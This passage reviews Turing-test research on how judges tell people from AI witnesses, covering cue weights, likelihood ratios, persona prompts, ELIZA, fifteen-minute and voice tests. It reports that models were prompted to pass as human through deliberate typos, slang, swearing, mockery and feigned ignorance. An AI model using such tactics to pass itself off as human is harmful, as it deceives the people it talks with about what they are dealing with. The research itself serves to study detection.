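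The comparison gives the second method some advantage, because the statistical model learned its weights from transcripts labelled with the right answers, and GPT-5 had drawn up the list of traits from the same 557 pairs. But part of the improvement probably carries over to other conversations. A shorter version with 16 traits also separated human from AI patients in medical conversations, though the AI there was the much older GPT-3.5.

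The weights are interesting in themselves. All 16 traits in the shorter version began as reasons for thinking a witness human, but nine of them ended up counting against it:

| Counted towards "human" | Weight | Counted towards "machine" | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief, casual replies | 1.37 | Natural, idiomatic phrasing | −0.73 |
| Small typos and uneven punctuation | 0.71 | Niche cultural references | −0.50 |
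| Lowercase texting style | 0.47 | Natural follow-up questions | −0.43 |
| Simple personal reasons for choices | 0.34 | Casual, playful humour | −0.31 |
| Impatience, ending the chat quickly | 0.26 | Casual slang and abbreviations | −0.22 |

(The table leaves out six traits with mostly smaller weights.) Each weight shows what a trait adds once the other 15 are known, which matters because traits such as slang and lowercase typing usually come together. The negative weight for slang means that if two witnesses were equally brief and equally careless with capitals, the one who used more slang was more likely to be the machine. It doesn't mean that machines used more slang than people overall. Read this way, the weights suggest that the machines tried a little too hard. They were brief and sloppy like the people, but also witty, idiomatic and curious about the judge.

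Several years earlier, Jakesch and colleagues had found the same gap between noticing cues and weighing them in human readers. They collected real self-descriptions from Airbnb hosts, freelance workers and users of a dating site, and trained versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3 to write more of them. Across their three main experiments, readers recognized machine-written profiles with 50% to 52% accuracy. Neither offering readers money for good performance nor telling them after each profile whether they had been right improved their accuracy.

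The researchers then asked another 1,300 people to mark whether the same profiles seemed nonsensical or repetitive, or had grammatical problems, without asking who had written them. A rule that called a profile machine-written if at least a third of its raters found it nonsensical or repetitive was right 58.8% of the time. That score is modest, but it is higher than the 51.7% scored by the readers who had tried to answer the question directly, so those readers failed to use evidence that ordinary people could see.

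Comparing the cues that swayed readers with the cues that worked shows where the verdicts went wrong:

| Feature of the profile | Effect on being judged AI | Relation to really being AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | Odds up 10.5% | Odds up 23% |
| Repetitive content | Odds up 8% | Odds up 47% |
| Grammatical problems | Odds up 5% | Odds down 15% |
| Long words, rare word pairs | More often judged AI | More often human |
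| First person, family topics | Less often judged AI | No clear relation |

Readers used the two reliable cues but gave repetition far too little weight. They took grammatical problems as a sign of the wrong kind of writer, and they took warm, personal content as a sign of a human writer, though it was just as common in the machine's profiles.

Mistakes that many people share are predictable, so anyone who knows about them can exploit them. When Jakesch and colleagues kept only the machine-written profiles that their models ranked in the top fifth for seeming human, new readers judged 65.7% of them to be human, compared with 51.7% of profiles by real people and 51.6% of unselected machine profiles. This increase came from selection alone, not from a better text-writing model. The researchers conclude that a machine can seem more human without becoming more intelligent, since mentioning one's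 family takes no special ability. That conclusion is sound for short profiles, where readers can't ask questions, but a witness in a live conversation also has to keep making sense.

### Cues that expire

Typos and bad grammar are reasonable evidence of a person unless someone has told a machine to make mistakes, which a judge has no way of knowing. Grammatical problems pointed to a human author in the profile experiments, as did small typos in the three-party transcripts. Nobody had told the machines in either study to make mistakes. But some bots in *Human or Not?* had instructions to misspell words, and there the cue didn't seem to help players.

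Cues can also lose their value when models change. Zhao and colleagues tested this with short stories about deception, irony and misunderstanding. People and models explained in writing why a character acted a certain way, and the researchers kept only correct explanations so that judges couldn't identify the machine by its errors. Each of 3,824 judges then read one explanation from a person and one from either GPT-4 or GPT-5. Half the judges had to find the human's explanation, and half the machine's.

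A statistical model using twelve features of the text told GPT-4's answers from people's with 98% accuracy, and GPT-5's with 92.5%. GPT-5 wrote more like a person, but its text still contained plenty of evidence that it came from a machine. Human judges' performance fell much more. The paper measured how well they told the two apart using d′, which fell from 1.36 with GPT-4 to 0.77 with GPT-5 for judges looking for the machine, and from 1.10 to 0.27 for those looking for the human. GPT-5 as a judge scored about 2 on either task.

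Length explains part of the decline. GPT-4's answers were longer than people's, and judges correctly treated a long answer as a sign of the machine. GPT-5's answers were no longer than people's, but they had denser punctuation and lacked typing errors. Judges made little use of either cue and still gave considerable weight to length. Zhao and colleagues suspect that people had learned a rule from earlier chatbots and not updated it. In support, they found that frequent chatbot users looking for the machine had stopped relying on length and used punctuation and typos instead. But frequent users had no advantage when looking for the human, which is what judges in a three-party Turing test have to do. The study also used single written answers from models that had not been told to imitate people, so the particular cues won't carry over to a witness with a persona.

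If judges are using outdated rules, showing them the right answers should help. Jakesch and colleagues found no benefit from this, but Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) did in *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*. They showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of passages about 100 words long, one by a person and one by GPT-4o continuing the same text. Half of the participants, chosen at random, learned after each pair whether they had been right. They averaged 65% correct over 17 pairs, compared with 55% for the others, and improved as the experiment went on. Because the groups were random, we know the feedback caused the difference, whereas the Turing test data can't establish the effect of any question or reason. Feedback may have failed with Jakesch and colleagues' profiles because the reliable cues were too weak to learn from a dozen examples.

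Milička and colleagues also found that feedback made participants rely less on two assumptions. Participants tended to assume that the passage they found easier to read was the human one. Without feedback, their odds of being right were almost eight times as high when that assumption was true as when it was false. With feedback, the ratio fell to about three and a half. Participants without feedback also expected machine text to be stiff and formal, and did worse when it wasn't, while those with feedback had largely stopped relying on this. Feedback also changed how confidence related to accuracy. When they felt completely certain, participants without feedback were wrong more than half the time, while those with feedback were at their most accurate.

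## Why do judges read mistakes, ignorance and rudeness as human?

The Czech readers who expected machine text to be stiff and formal were judging each passage partly by what they thought a machine would write. In their 2026 explanation of Turing test verdicts, Jones and Bergen similarly suggest that a judge compares a witness with expectations of how people behave and how machines behave. A witness can seem human by matching the first, departing from the second, or both.

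### Two expectations and a ratio

Jones and Bergen put this in words only, but a formula that fits it already existed. McCoy and Ullman (2018), in *A Minimal Turing Test*, measure how strongly a word suggests a human speaker by a likelihood ratio, which works equally well for any other cue:

strength of a cue = P(cue given human) / P(cue given machine)

Each P is the probability that the judge would expect to see the cue from that kind of witness. A ratio above 1 favours "human", a ratio below 1 favours "machine", and a ratio of 1 tells the judge nothing. Multiplying the judge's starting odds by the ratio gives the new odds. Here is an invented judge who starts at 50%:

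| Cue | Expected from people | Expected from machines | Ratio | Judge's new estimate that the witness is human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer to a sum | 90% | 99% | 0.91 | 48% |
| Wrong answer to a sum | 10% | 1% | 10 | 91% |
| At least one typo | 30% | 3% | 10 | 91% |
| No typos | 70% | 97% | 0.72 | 42% |

A correct sum barely changes this judge's mind, because the judge expects almost anybody to get it right. A wrong sum would be as persuasive as a typo, but the judge expects one only about once in 18 tries, so asking for sums usually wastes a question. Typos should appear three times as often, and the judge doesn't have to ask for them. Someone could therefore find arithmetic mistakes persuasive and still never test for them.

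Most people in this example make no typos. A typo suggests a person only because the judge thinks a machine is even less likely to make one. Rudeness can seem human for the same reason, even though most strangers are polite. Real judges presumably don't multiply odds in their heads, but the ratio shows whether a given pair of expectations should move them toward "human" or "machine".

### Too bad to be an AI

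Judges in the three-party study picked ELIZA over a real person in 23% of rounds. Some may have been gullible or inattentive, but Jones and Bergen found that many chose ELIZA because it didn't behave as they expected an AI to. One wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude", and another mentioned sarcasm. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, includes more of these explanations. One judge chose ELIZA because it was "not helping, which AI doesn't know how to do". Another was completely certain that ELIZA was a "Typical confused person".

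Judges had reasoned similarly on the public website, where some thought ELIZA was "too bad" to be a current model. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* adds that ELIZA lacks the wordiness and helpfulness of a modern chatbot, and that its replies are too vague to contain factual errors.

The judges got the bottom half of the ratio wrong. They were probably right that ChatGPT would hardly ever answer a plain question with an irritating question of its own. But they seem to have considered only modern chatbots, and they were talking to ELIZA, a sixty-year-old program. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 didn't make this mistake. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024), both models judged transcripts of earlier Turing tests and identified ELIZA as a machine every time.

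If this explanation is right, ELIZA should do better with judges who have recently talked to cleverer machines. On the public website, it passed in 15% of judges' first games and about 24% of their later ones. The difference fits the explanation, but there were only 39 first games, so it could easily be due to chance.

Some verdicts don't fit this explanation. One judge was 99% confident that ELIZA was human because it had "a sense of reasoning", which looks more like the familiar tendency to see understanding in a simple program. Another picked ELIZA because the real person had been unpleasant, writing, "I hope a real human wouldn't be this hostile". This judge took hostility as a sign of a machine, although a different judge took rudeness as a sign of a person. Perhaps the two had different expectations, but if researchers infer a judge's expectations from the verdict, they can explain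 any verdict. To test the explanation, they need to measure expectations separately.

### People who fail the test

Judges called real people human in 66% of games on the public website and 67% in the 2024 experiment. Jones and Bergen argue that these figures fall well short of 100% because people are easy to recognize only while machines imitate them poorly. As judges become more confident in AI, they should mistake more people for machines.

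The ratio shows how this could happen. Suppose a witness describes their job sensibly. A judge in 1991 might have expected that from 90% of people and 5% of programs, a ratio of 18, and gone from 50% to 95% sure that the witness was human. A judge today might expect it from 90% of people and 95% of machines, and go from 50% to 49%. Because an equally good answer now barely changes the judge's estimate, the verdict depends on smaller things, such as whether the judge finds the witness's slang forced.

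Judges at the first Loebner Prize recognized people more often, in 17 of 20 cases. At least one of their three mistakes came from thinking a Shakespeare expert knew too much to be human. But the topics and rules were so different that the comparison is only suggestive.

A better test is whether people who think more highly of AI make worse judges. After their last round, but before they learned their results, participants in the three-party study rated how intelligent they thought AI was. Among the Prolific workers, those who gave higher ratings had picked the real person less often (p = 0.03), which fits the account. There was no significant relation among the students. Jones and Bergen tested many characteristics of the judges, so one result of this size could be due to chance. Struggling to identify the machines may also have led judges to rate AI as more intelligent.

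*Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* suggests that players on the public website may have assumed few other people were online, which would also explain the low rate there. This assumption would affect their starting odds rather than the ratio. A judge who thinks only a quarter of witnesses are human starts at odds of 1 to 3 and needs evidence with a combined ratio above 3 before "human" becomes the better answer.

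A growing expectation of machines doesn't seem to explain the low rate at which judges recognised people as human. Only 17% of the witnesses in the games that Jones and Bergen analysed were human, and the site revealed who each witness had been, so regular players could have learned to expect machines. If they had, they should have doubted real people more than newcomers did. But judges called people human in 63% of first games and about 68% of later ones.

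### More human than the humans

GPT-4.5's 73% win rate is the strangest of these results, because no machine should be able to beat people at being human. Jones and Bergen argue that the test measures humanlikeness only indirectly, by how well a witness fits the judge's idea of a person or how badly it fits the judge's idea of a machine, and that a machine can do better than a person on either count.

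In a hypothetical test, a judge questions two witnesses, one a person and the other a machine. The first witness answers in a polite, complete sentence, which the judge expects from 50% of people and 80% of machines, a ratio of 0.625. The second sends four dry words with no full stop, which the judge expects from 10% of people and 1% of machines, a ratio of 10. McCoy and Ullman show that dividing the second ratio by the first gives the odds that the person wrote the short reply and the machine the polite one, rather than the reverse. Here the odds are 10 / 0.625, or 16 to 1, so the judge should be 94% sure that the second witness is the human, although five times as many people write like the first. A machine can therefore pass as the human by writing in a way that judges rarely expect from machines, even if most people don't write that way either.

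One judge in the study wrote that GPT-4.5 "had human vibes" and that the real person had "human imitation vibes". More confident judges were more often right against ELIZA, but Jones and Bergen found that they were less often right against GPT-4.5 with its persona. If judges had been guessing, their confidence should have had no relation to accuracy, so they seem to have misread the evidence and formed strong impressions that led them to the wrong witness.

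Like human judges, GPT-4 can call a machine human more often than it does real people. When it judged transcripts in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, it called 35% of the real people human and 71% of the conversations with the most successful GPT-4 witness. That gives a d′ of about −0.9, similar to people's result with GPT-4.5. The original judges had called the same GPT-4 witness human 51% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with the original judges in 44% of cases, so it probably wasn't making the same mistakes.

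An obvious objection to saying that GPT-4.5 passed is that a machine is supposed to pass when judges can't distinguish it from a person. These judges did distinguish it, by choosing it as the human too often. Reversing all their verdicts would give the right answer 73% of the time.

Jones and Bergen reply that people also differ in how human they seem. If two people competed as witnesses, one might win more often because of their personality or how they express themselves. A successful machine only has to seem more human than most people, just as it might write better poetry than most people. Brian Christian, named the most human human at the 2009 Loebner Prize, is an example. He describes in Smithsonian Magazine's *Man or Computer?* how he filled his replies with personal details and paid as much attention to style as to content. None of the judges mistook him for a computer, which set him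 apart from other human witnesses.

The comparison with Christian shows that a high score doesn't by itself mark a witness as a machine. But it's unclear whether 73% is within the human range. The witnesses in every round of the study were one person and one machine, so nobody knows how often the most convincing person would beat other people. GPT-4.5 played one carefully chosen character 254 times, while its opponents were many different people, each a witness in about four rounds.

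Reversing the verdicts would work against GPT-4.5, but it would make judges wrong 77% of the time against ELIZA, and a judge doesn't know which machine is on the screen. So GPT-4.5 is "indistinguishable" from a person if the word means that judges couldn't tell which witness was human, but not if it means that they reacted to both in the same way.

### Sums, robots and "poop"

People expected machines to be flawless long before there were language models. In 1950, Turing considered the objection that machines can't make mistakes, so an interrogator could identify one by the "deadly accuracy" of its arithmetic. He replied that a machine built for the imitation game would make deliberate errors to confuse the interrogator.

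The wrong sum among Turing's sample answers may be an example of a humanlike mistake. It is 100 too low, as it would be if someone adding 34,957 and 70,764 on paper forgot to carry a 1 into the hundreds column. Turing doesn't say whether the error was intentional, but he does warn that a faulty machine might reveal itself by choosing an unsuitable kind of mistake. Seventy years later, judges on the public website similarly complained that some witnesses' spelling errors were unconvincing.

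McCoy and Ullman measured people's expectations in 2018, several years before ChatGPT. They asked 936 people recruited online to imagine standing unseen before a judge, next to a smart robot. The person and the robot each give the judge one word from an English dictionary. The judge then decides which is human, and the other dies.

The participants came up with 428 different words. The commonest were "love" (134 people), "compassion" (33), "human" (30) and "please" (25). When McCoy and Ullman sorted the words into ten groups by meaning, the largest group was bodily functions and profanities, with 196 people. By the majority view of three raters, 40% of participants chose a word to do with feelings and experience, such as "empathy", and only 7% chose one to do with abilities such as thought, planning or self-control. (The raters often disagreed, but the gap is wide.)

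McCoy and Ullman then took the most popular word from each group, showed each of 2,084 other people a pair of these ten words, and asked which word came from the human. On average, 70% of those who saw a given pair agreed. "Poop" did best overall, and "love", "mercy" and "compassion" also did well. "Robot" did worst, and "human" also did badly, though it was the third most popular choice among people trying to prove they were human. In general, a word's popularity was a poor guide to its success. King's College London's *AI Festival Family Day results* describes an informal repeat with visitors, who split about evenly on many pairs but consistently favoured one word on some others.

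Every word in the experiment came from a person, so no verdict could be right or wrong. The results show only what people expected, which is the evidence needed to test the two-expectations account. They also suggest why obvious signs of humanity can fail. A person might say "human", but judges may have thought a robot would say it too. It is much harder to imagine a robot choosing "poop". McCoy and Ullman suggest that a charged word provokes an emotion, whereas a word such as "love" only names one. If so, "poop" may have succeeded for the same reason that swearing at partners worked for players in the online game *Human or Not?*.

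The imaginary death sentence probably prompted some of the words, especially "please" and "mercy". A one-word test also covers very little of what a judge hears in a conversation.

### When machines copy the cue

A robot that had read McCoy and Ullman's paper would also say "poop", and the judge would have to guess again. The same thing happens to typos if a developer tells a model to misspell words. If the model does so in 40% of its conversations, compared with 30% for people, the true ratio for a typo falls from 10 to 0.75. The invented judge in the table, who still uses the old ratio, becomes 91% sure that a witness who makes a typo is human, when the right figure is 43%. Typos are then weak evidence of a machine. Colloquial Finnish became stronger evidence of one when GPT-5.2 used it more than the human witnesses did.

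Bots can pass as human by copying people, even without language. *Machine Impostors Can Avoid Human Detection* (Müller et al., 2023) tested this with participants who could communicate only by moving a shape around a two-dimensional space, and who had to find ways to show that they were human. As the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Sample Project* explains, they could repeat signals that had worked before or respond to what their partner was doing. The bots, which copied earlier human behaviour, avoided detection and prevented people from settling on stable signals. This makes sense, because a bot can record and replay a signal that everyone recognizes.

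A cue stays useful only if machines can't produce it or their makers won't let them. Ignorance was associated with correct verdicts in the three-party study, but it is particularly easy to fake, since anyone can tell a knowledgeable model to say that it doesn't know. Rudeness is slightly harder to fake because companies train their chatbots to be polite. But the prompt for GPT-4's most successful character on the public website included instructions to swear occasionally and make fun of the judge.

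### Do judges catch up?

If verdicts depend on expectations, they should change as people get used to machines that type in lowercase and make mistakes. Jones and Bergen think this could happen quickly. So far, there is little evidence either way.

Players on the public website got better with practice at recognizing both people and machines. But they chose how long to continue, and 88% played fewer than four games, so the improvement comes largely from an unusually keen minority. In the three-party study, where judges got no feedback until the end, the Prolific workers improved over their four rounds but the students did not. Each judge was also scheduled to face two machines with the same persona, and Jones and Bergen found no reliable sign that either group did better against the second.

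Only one comparison comes close to repeating the same test at a later date. LLaMa with its persona won 65% of its rounds against Prolific workers in the original study and 56% in a later version. Judges may have become better at spotting the model, but chance alone would produce a fall like this about one time in 18. The later judges also had fifteen minutes to decide instead of five.

A proper repeat would use the same model, persona and time limit every year, with new judges from the same source. Researchers would need a model they can keep, such as LLaMa, which anyone with enough computing power can download and run. OpenAI had already withdrawn GPT-4.5 by the time Jones and Bergen ran their follow-up. In a two-party test, researchers would also need to track how often judges recognize real people, to tell whether judges have become better at detecting AI or just more suspicious of everyone.

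A falling win rate would show that judges were changing, but not that their expectations were the reason. To test this, researchers could ask judges before each test how often they would expect a typo, an insult or an "idk" from a person and from a machine, then calculate each judge's ratio of the two for each cue. If the account is right, typos should most sway judges with a high ratio for typos, and should influence judges less as that ratio falls. In their surveys, Jones and Bergen asked judges about their familiarity with language models and, in the three-party study, their opinion of AI's intelligence, but not about particular cues.

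Judges might also adapt by replacing one bad rule with another. To test this, researchers could have judges face a machine that makes typos over several sessions, give a random half of them feedback, and then switch without warning to a machine that spells perfectly. Judges who had only learned that typos mean a machine would do worse than before.

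## What changes with more time, shared background, reading or voice?

Most of the verdicts so far came after about five minutes of typing between strangers. A judge with more time can ask more questions, and sharing a campus or a hobby with the human witness helps the judge choose better ones. Someone who only reads a finished conversation can't ask questions at all, while someone who listens to a speaker can hear cues that are missing from text. Researchers have tried all of these changes, but usually alongside other changes, so the effects are hard to separate.

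### Fifteen minutes instead of five

Jones and Bergen repeated their three-party test with fifteen-minute conversations that judges couldn't end early, to answer the complaint that five minutes is too short. The 205 participants, all Prolific workers, completed 396 games, and the typical conversation grew from 8 messages to 22. They replaced GPT-4.5 with GPT-5 and kept the same persona prompt. The table compares the machines' win rates with those from the earlier Prolific group.

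| Machine witness | Five minutes | Fifteen minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 76% of 147 rounds | no longer available |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% of 150 rounds |
| LLaMa with persona | 65% of 139 rounds | 56% of 151 rounds |
| ELIZA | 27% of 73 rounds | 17% of 95 rounds |

Both language models passed again, although GPT-5's lead over real people is only just significant (p = 0.05 after a correction for multiple tests).

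The extra time may have helped judges a little. LLaMa and ELIZA each lost about ten points. Either fall alone could be chance, but two falls that large would occur together by chance only about once in 90 times. The judges were also different people, tested months later, so the extra time isn't the only possible reason. Even if it was the reason, judges facing LLaMa only went from preferring the machine to more or less guessing.

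In the fifteen-minute study, judges who exchanged more messages were no more accurate. In the five-minute games, judges in longer conversations were more often right about LLaMa and less often right about ELIZA. But judges could end those games whenever they liked, so a game may have run long only because the judge couldn't decide.

GPT-5.2 also passed the untimed Finnish test. Games lasted up to 100 minutes, but judges had to answer questions as well as ask them, and each asked only about five.

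The Finnish data better show how judges' cues change during a game. By Segersven and Henttonen's count, half of the 36 judges relied on language in their first round. In later rounds only 28% of judgments relied on it, while the share based on signs of a personal self rose from 28% to 44%. Judges therefore moved from the worst cue towards a better one, but their final verdicts were still no better than chance. A long conversation should make consistency a more useful cue, and should help it more than any other, because the witness has more earlier answers to contradict, but judges seldom relied on it.

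### A test that GPT-4-Turbo failed

In *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025) ran another three-party test of about the same length, though they set no time limit. They aimed to follow Turing's instructions more closely than earlier studies had. Judges correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games.

| | Jones and Bergen's fifteen-minute test | Temtsin and colleagues |
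|---|---|---|
| Language model | GPT-5 and LLaMa | GPT-4-Turbo |
| Style the prompt asked for | Casual and brief, with some slang | Formal |
| Length of a game | 15 minutes | No limit, about 14 minutes on average |
| Setting | Online | In person, on a campus |
| Judges | Paid online workers | People who weren't AI experts |
| Games with a language model | 301 | 37 |
| Correct verdicts | 41% (GPT-5), 44% (LLaMa) | 97% |

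Time can't explain this gap, because the games lasted about equally long and Temtsin and colleagues found no effect of duration among their own.

GPT-4-Turbo's age probably explains some of its low win rate, but not all of it. It won 3% of its 37 games, while GPT-4o, a newer model, won 21% of its five-minute rounds without a persona, and ELIZA won 17% of its fifteen-minute rounds. With so few games, GPT-4-Turbo's true rate could be as high as 14%, but that would still be low for a model so much more capable than ELIZA.

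The prompt is a more likely explanation. Many judges take formal writing as a sign of a machine, so an instruction to write formally would have been worse than no instruction about style. The setting may also have mattered, since people who come to a campus to take part might concentrate harder than online workers. Neither study gave the same model both a formal and a casual prompt, which would show how much of the gap is due to style.

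Temtsin and colleagues conclude that claims about language models passing the test are unsupported. Their result shows that GPT-4-Turbo failed with that prompt, and that ordinary judges can be almost perfect at identifying a machine that keeps its usual manner, but it isn't evidence that GPT-5 would fail if it used a casual manner.

### Judges who know the same places

The students in the five-minute study attended the same university as their human witnesses, so they could ask about the latest slang or where to get lunch on campus. The Prolific workers had little in common apart from the website that was paying them. Students did better against every machine:

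| Machine witness | Win rate with students | Win rate with Prolific workers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% |
| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% |

The gap for LLaMa with its persona is far too large to be due to chance, but the gap for GPT-4.5 with its persona could easily be. So there is no clear evidence that sharing a campus helped judges detect GPT-4.5, the most convincing machine.

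Jones and Bergen suggest that common ground is one reason the students did better. They had given the models some of it too, including the current schedule of psychology courses, but not everyday details such as which lunch place has the long queue. The students were also younger, about 21 on average compared with about 39 for the Prolific workers. A student has probably read thousands of messages from people close in age to the 19-year-old persona, and so may notice slightly wrong slang more quickly. Jones and Bergen never paired students with human witnesses from another university, so their results can't separate the effect of local knowledge from that of age or general skill at the game.

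A shared hobby gives judges a different kind of common ground. Segersven and Arminen (2025), in *Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock?*, had rock climbers ask whatever they thought would distinguish a fellow climber from ChatGPT-4. The model passed in several areas of climbing talk. Segersven and Henttonen later wrote that it was fluent in the slang and facts but couldn't talk convincingly about physical experience, such as fear on the rock or the discipline of training.

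The climbing test seems to contradict the three-party study, where questions about human experience were among the least useful. Perhaps such questions work only when the judge has had an experience people rarely write about. A climber who has been frightened halfway up a wall knows what people notice at that moment and what they leave out. But the climbing test was a small pilot with a model now several generations old, and Finnish judges who relied on cues about contact with the physical world did no better than chance.

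Segersven and Henttonen draw on sociology, where researchers have used imitation games for two decades to study whether outsiders can pass as members of a group. They argue that a judge catches an impostor when the judge is better at recognizing a member than the impostor is at sounding like one. A model's success among American online workers therefore may not carry over to climbers, nurses or people from one small town. But their own prediction about Finland failed, which suggests that insiders won't always win.

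### Reading instead of asking

People often come across bots in other people's conversations, such as the replies to a social media post. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, Ishika Rathi and three colleagues tested judges in this position. They took 500 transcripts from the public-website Turing test, half of them with human witnesses, and had 109 undergraduates read 50 each.

People who only read the conversations were right 48.6% of the time, compared with 64.8% for the people who had held them. Readers called the most successful GPT-4 witness human in 78% of cases and real people human in 58%, which gives a d′ of about −0.6. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were less accurate than the human readers when they judged the conversations, with 31% and 36% of their verdicts correct.

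The student readers may have been less motivated than the volunteers who had played on the website, so the gap might not be due to reading alone. But they recognized real people and ELIZA about as well as the live judges had, and did worse only on the language models. If they had not been paying attention, they should have made more mistakes about ELIZA too.

Someone reading a transcript has only the text to go on and can't press a witness who dodges a question, type nonsense to see what happens, or notice how long a reply took. Much like live judges, readers most often explained "human" verdicts by plausible replies and an informal tone, and "machine" verdicts by unnatural responses. A good persona supplies the plausibility and informality. In *A moral Turing test*, people read short justifications for moral choices and judged whether a person or a model had written them. Length, typing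 errors, first-person pronouns and cost-benefit words such as "lives" and "save" influenced their judgments.

The students were less accurate on longer transcripts, even though these contained more evidence. Rathi and colleagues suspect that the live judges had ended conversations early when something revealed whether the witness was human, which would make the shorter transcripts easier to judge.

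In a much larger study, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges (*Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, *Nature Human Behaviour*, October 2026). They used three language tasks and three visual ones. In most of the tasks, judges saw a finished answer and had to say whether it came from a person or a machine.

The 2025 preprint *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues) also describes the conversation task, in which pairs of people, pairs of machines and mixed pairs chatted for 24 messages about subjects such as technology or music. Nobody told them whether their partner was human or asked them to find out. Judges who read these chats labelled people as human 66% of the time and machines as machines 47% of the time. This gives a d′ of 0.34, the same as for GPT-4 in the live two-party test of 2024, although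 many of the machines here were older and weaker.

Judges did better when a chat included one person and one machine. They called the machine human 44% of the time in these chats and 57% of the time when two machines were talking. (One sentence in the preprint states the opposite, but these are its figures.) One chatbot, Blenderbot, passed as human in 67% of its chats with other machines, slightly more often than people did when talking to each other, but in only 49% of its chats with people. Zhang and colleagues take this to suggest that judges are better at comparing two speakers than at judging one on its own. A real person in the chat gives judges something to compare the machine with. Longer conversations helped only slightly, even at 48 messages.

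An older version of the preprint, by Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues (2022), also included a live three-party test of GPT-3.5-Turbo. Each judge could ask 1, 5, 10 or 20 questions, and saw a person's answer and the model's answer to each. The judges were right every time, even with a single question, although ChatGPT-3.5 had been one of the better imitators among the models in the reading task. The live judges chose their own questions, often personal ones about age or family, and the model had trouble expressing human values and emotions. They also knew that exactly one witness was human. It isn't clear from the experiment which of these advantages helped most.

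The other tasks in the study involved much less text. Judges called human-written image captions human 67% of the time and machine-written ones 54% of the time. For word association, where each answer was a single word, the figures were 58% and 53%, so judges could hardly tell the two apart. The visual tasks asked for the main colour in a scene, three objects in it, or the path a viewer's eyes took across it. These answers give judges no personality or tone to go by, and a single word can't show much style.

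Simple statistical classifiers still found differences. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Can You Spot the Bot?*, one recognized 91% of the machines' word associations, compared with 47% for people. Zhang and colleagues also found almost no relation between how well a system imitated people and how well it scored on the usual measures of AI performance.

### Hearing a voice

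Turing had witnesses type so that their voices would not give them away, and that precaution still made sense for the speech systems of 2025. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested nine speech-to-speech systems, which listen to speech and answer aloud, including voice versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Twenty-eight volunteers recorded short conversations with the systems in English or Chinese, most of them 20 to 60 seconds long. Visitors to an online game then listened to recordings and decided whether the second speaker was a person or a machine.

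The game collected 2,968 verdicts from 397 people, who were right about 73% of the time. The systems' pass rates ranged from 7% to 31%, while real people passed 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. Across all systems, d′ was about 1.5, so listeners told people and machines apart much more clearly than judges did in most of the typed tests. They did this without being able to ask questions, a restriction that had left readers of typed conversations guessing.

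Li and colleagues also made recordings in which text-to-speech software read out a script. Some scripts were lightly edited conversations between real people, and GPT-4o wrote the others. These recordings passed as human 36% of the time, for a d′ of about 0.9. Sound alone therefore seems to reveal a good deal, since listeners rejected most of these recordings even though many of the words had come from people. The speech-to-speech systems did worse again, so something besides the quality of the voice must have counted against most of them. (The comparison is rough, because the scripted recordings used different voice software.)

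To find out what was wrong with the systems, the researchers had people rate the recordings on 18 traits. The systems scored close to humans for logical coherence and for remembering what had been said earlier, but much worse for how they sounded. Their rhythm was too regular, they stressed the wrong words or none, and they rarely said "um", hedged or audibly breathed. They expressed little emotion in their words and even less in their voices. They also agreed, apologized and thanked people too much. When a volunteer mentioned a plan to spend five days travelling around Korea, a typical system might respond with exaggerated enthusiasm.

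These ratings are evidence of how well the cues indicate whether a speaker is human. They don't show which cues the listeners in the game relied on, because different people did the rating. But the listeners probably didn't ignore the voice, given how they reacted to human words read by a machine.

Speech also removes the persona's easiest ways of seeming human. A model needs no special ability to type in lowercase or leave out a full stop, but listeners can't hear those habits. The spoken equivalents, such as a well-placed pause or a breath before a long sentence, depend on how well the system controls its voice. Judges learn little from coherence in either medium, because machines are now coherent too.

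The test may still exaggerate how much harder speech is to fake. Some of the systems were told to play a role, such as the volunteer's mother, and some were told to sound more human, but none had instructions as detailed as the persona prompt that worked for GPT-4.5. Other choices in the study favoured the machines. The researchers discarded recordings in which a system admitted to being an AI, left out many human conversations with interruptions, and evened out the pauses between speakers. In a live call, a listener could also use those pauses as a cue, and could interrupt to see how the other speaker responded.

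### Does experience help?

People who knew a lot about AI weren't better judges in the typed Turing tests. Jones and Bergen asked participants how much they knew about language models and how often they used chatbots. Neither answer predicted accuracy consistently in the five-minute studies, or at all in the fifteen-minute one. Rathi and colleagues found no relation among their readers either. In the three-party study, students had some idea of how well they had done, but the Prolific workers didn't.

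In other studies, more experienced judges were more accurate. In the speech test, the listeners most familiar with AI were right 78.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the least familiar. Zhang and colleagues gave their language tasks to 33 AI experts, who recognized machine answers more accurately than other judges had.

The studies may disagree partly because they measured experience differently. Working in AI is a stricter standard than reporting daily chatbot use. Younger listeners also did better in the speech test, so the apparent effect of familiarity may partly be an effect of age. Jones and Bergen's groups were so small that a modest advantage could have gone undetected.

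The machines also differed. The voice systems still had obvious habits, which people who talk to such systems every week have had many chances to learn. The persona prompt replaces a chatbot's usual habits with others, so knowing the usual ones helps less. This would also explain why judges with no expertise in AI were nearly perfect at identifying GPT-4-Turbo when it wrote formally, since by 2025 most people had probably seen enough chatbot prose to recognize it.

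Practice on the right kind of witness may help more than general knowledge. Rathi and colleagues' readers became slightly more accurate over their 50 transcripts, although nobody told them whether they had been right (p = 0.04). Many said they first checked for formality and good grammar, and later became suspicious of forced slang and excessive informality. This change made sense because the language models had been instructed to be casual.

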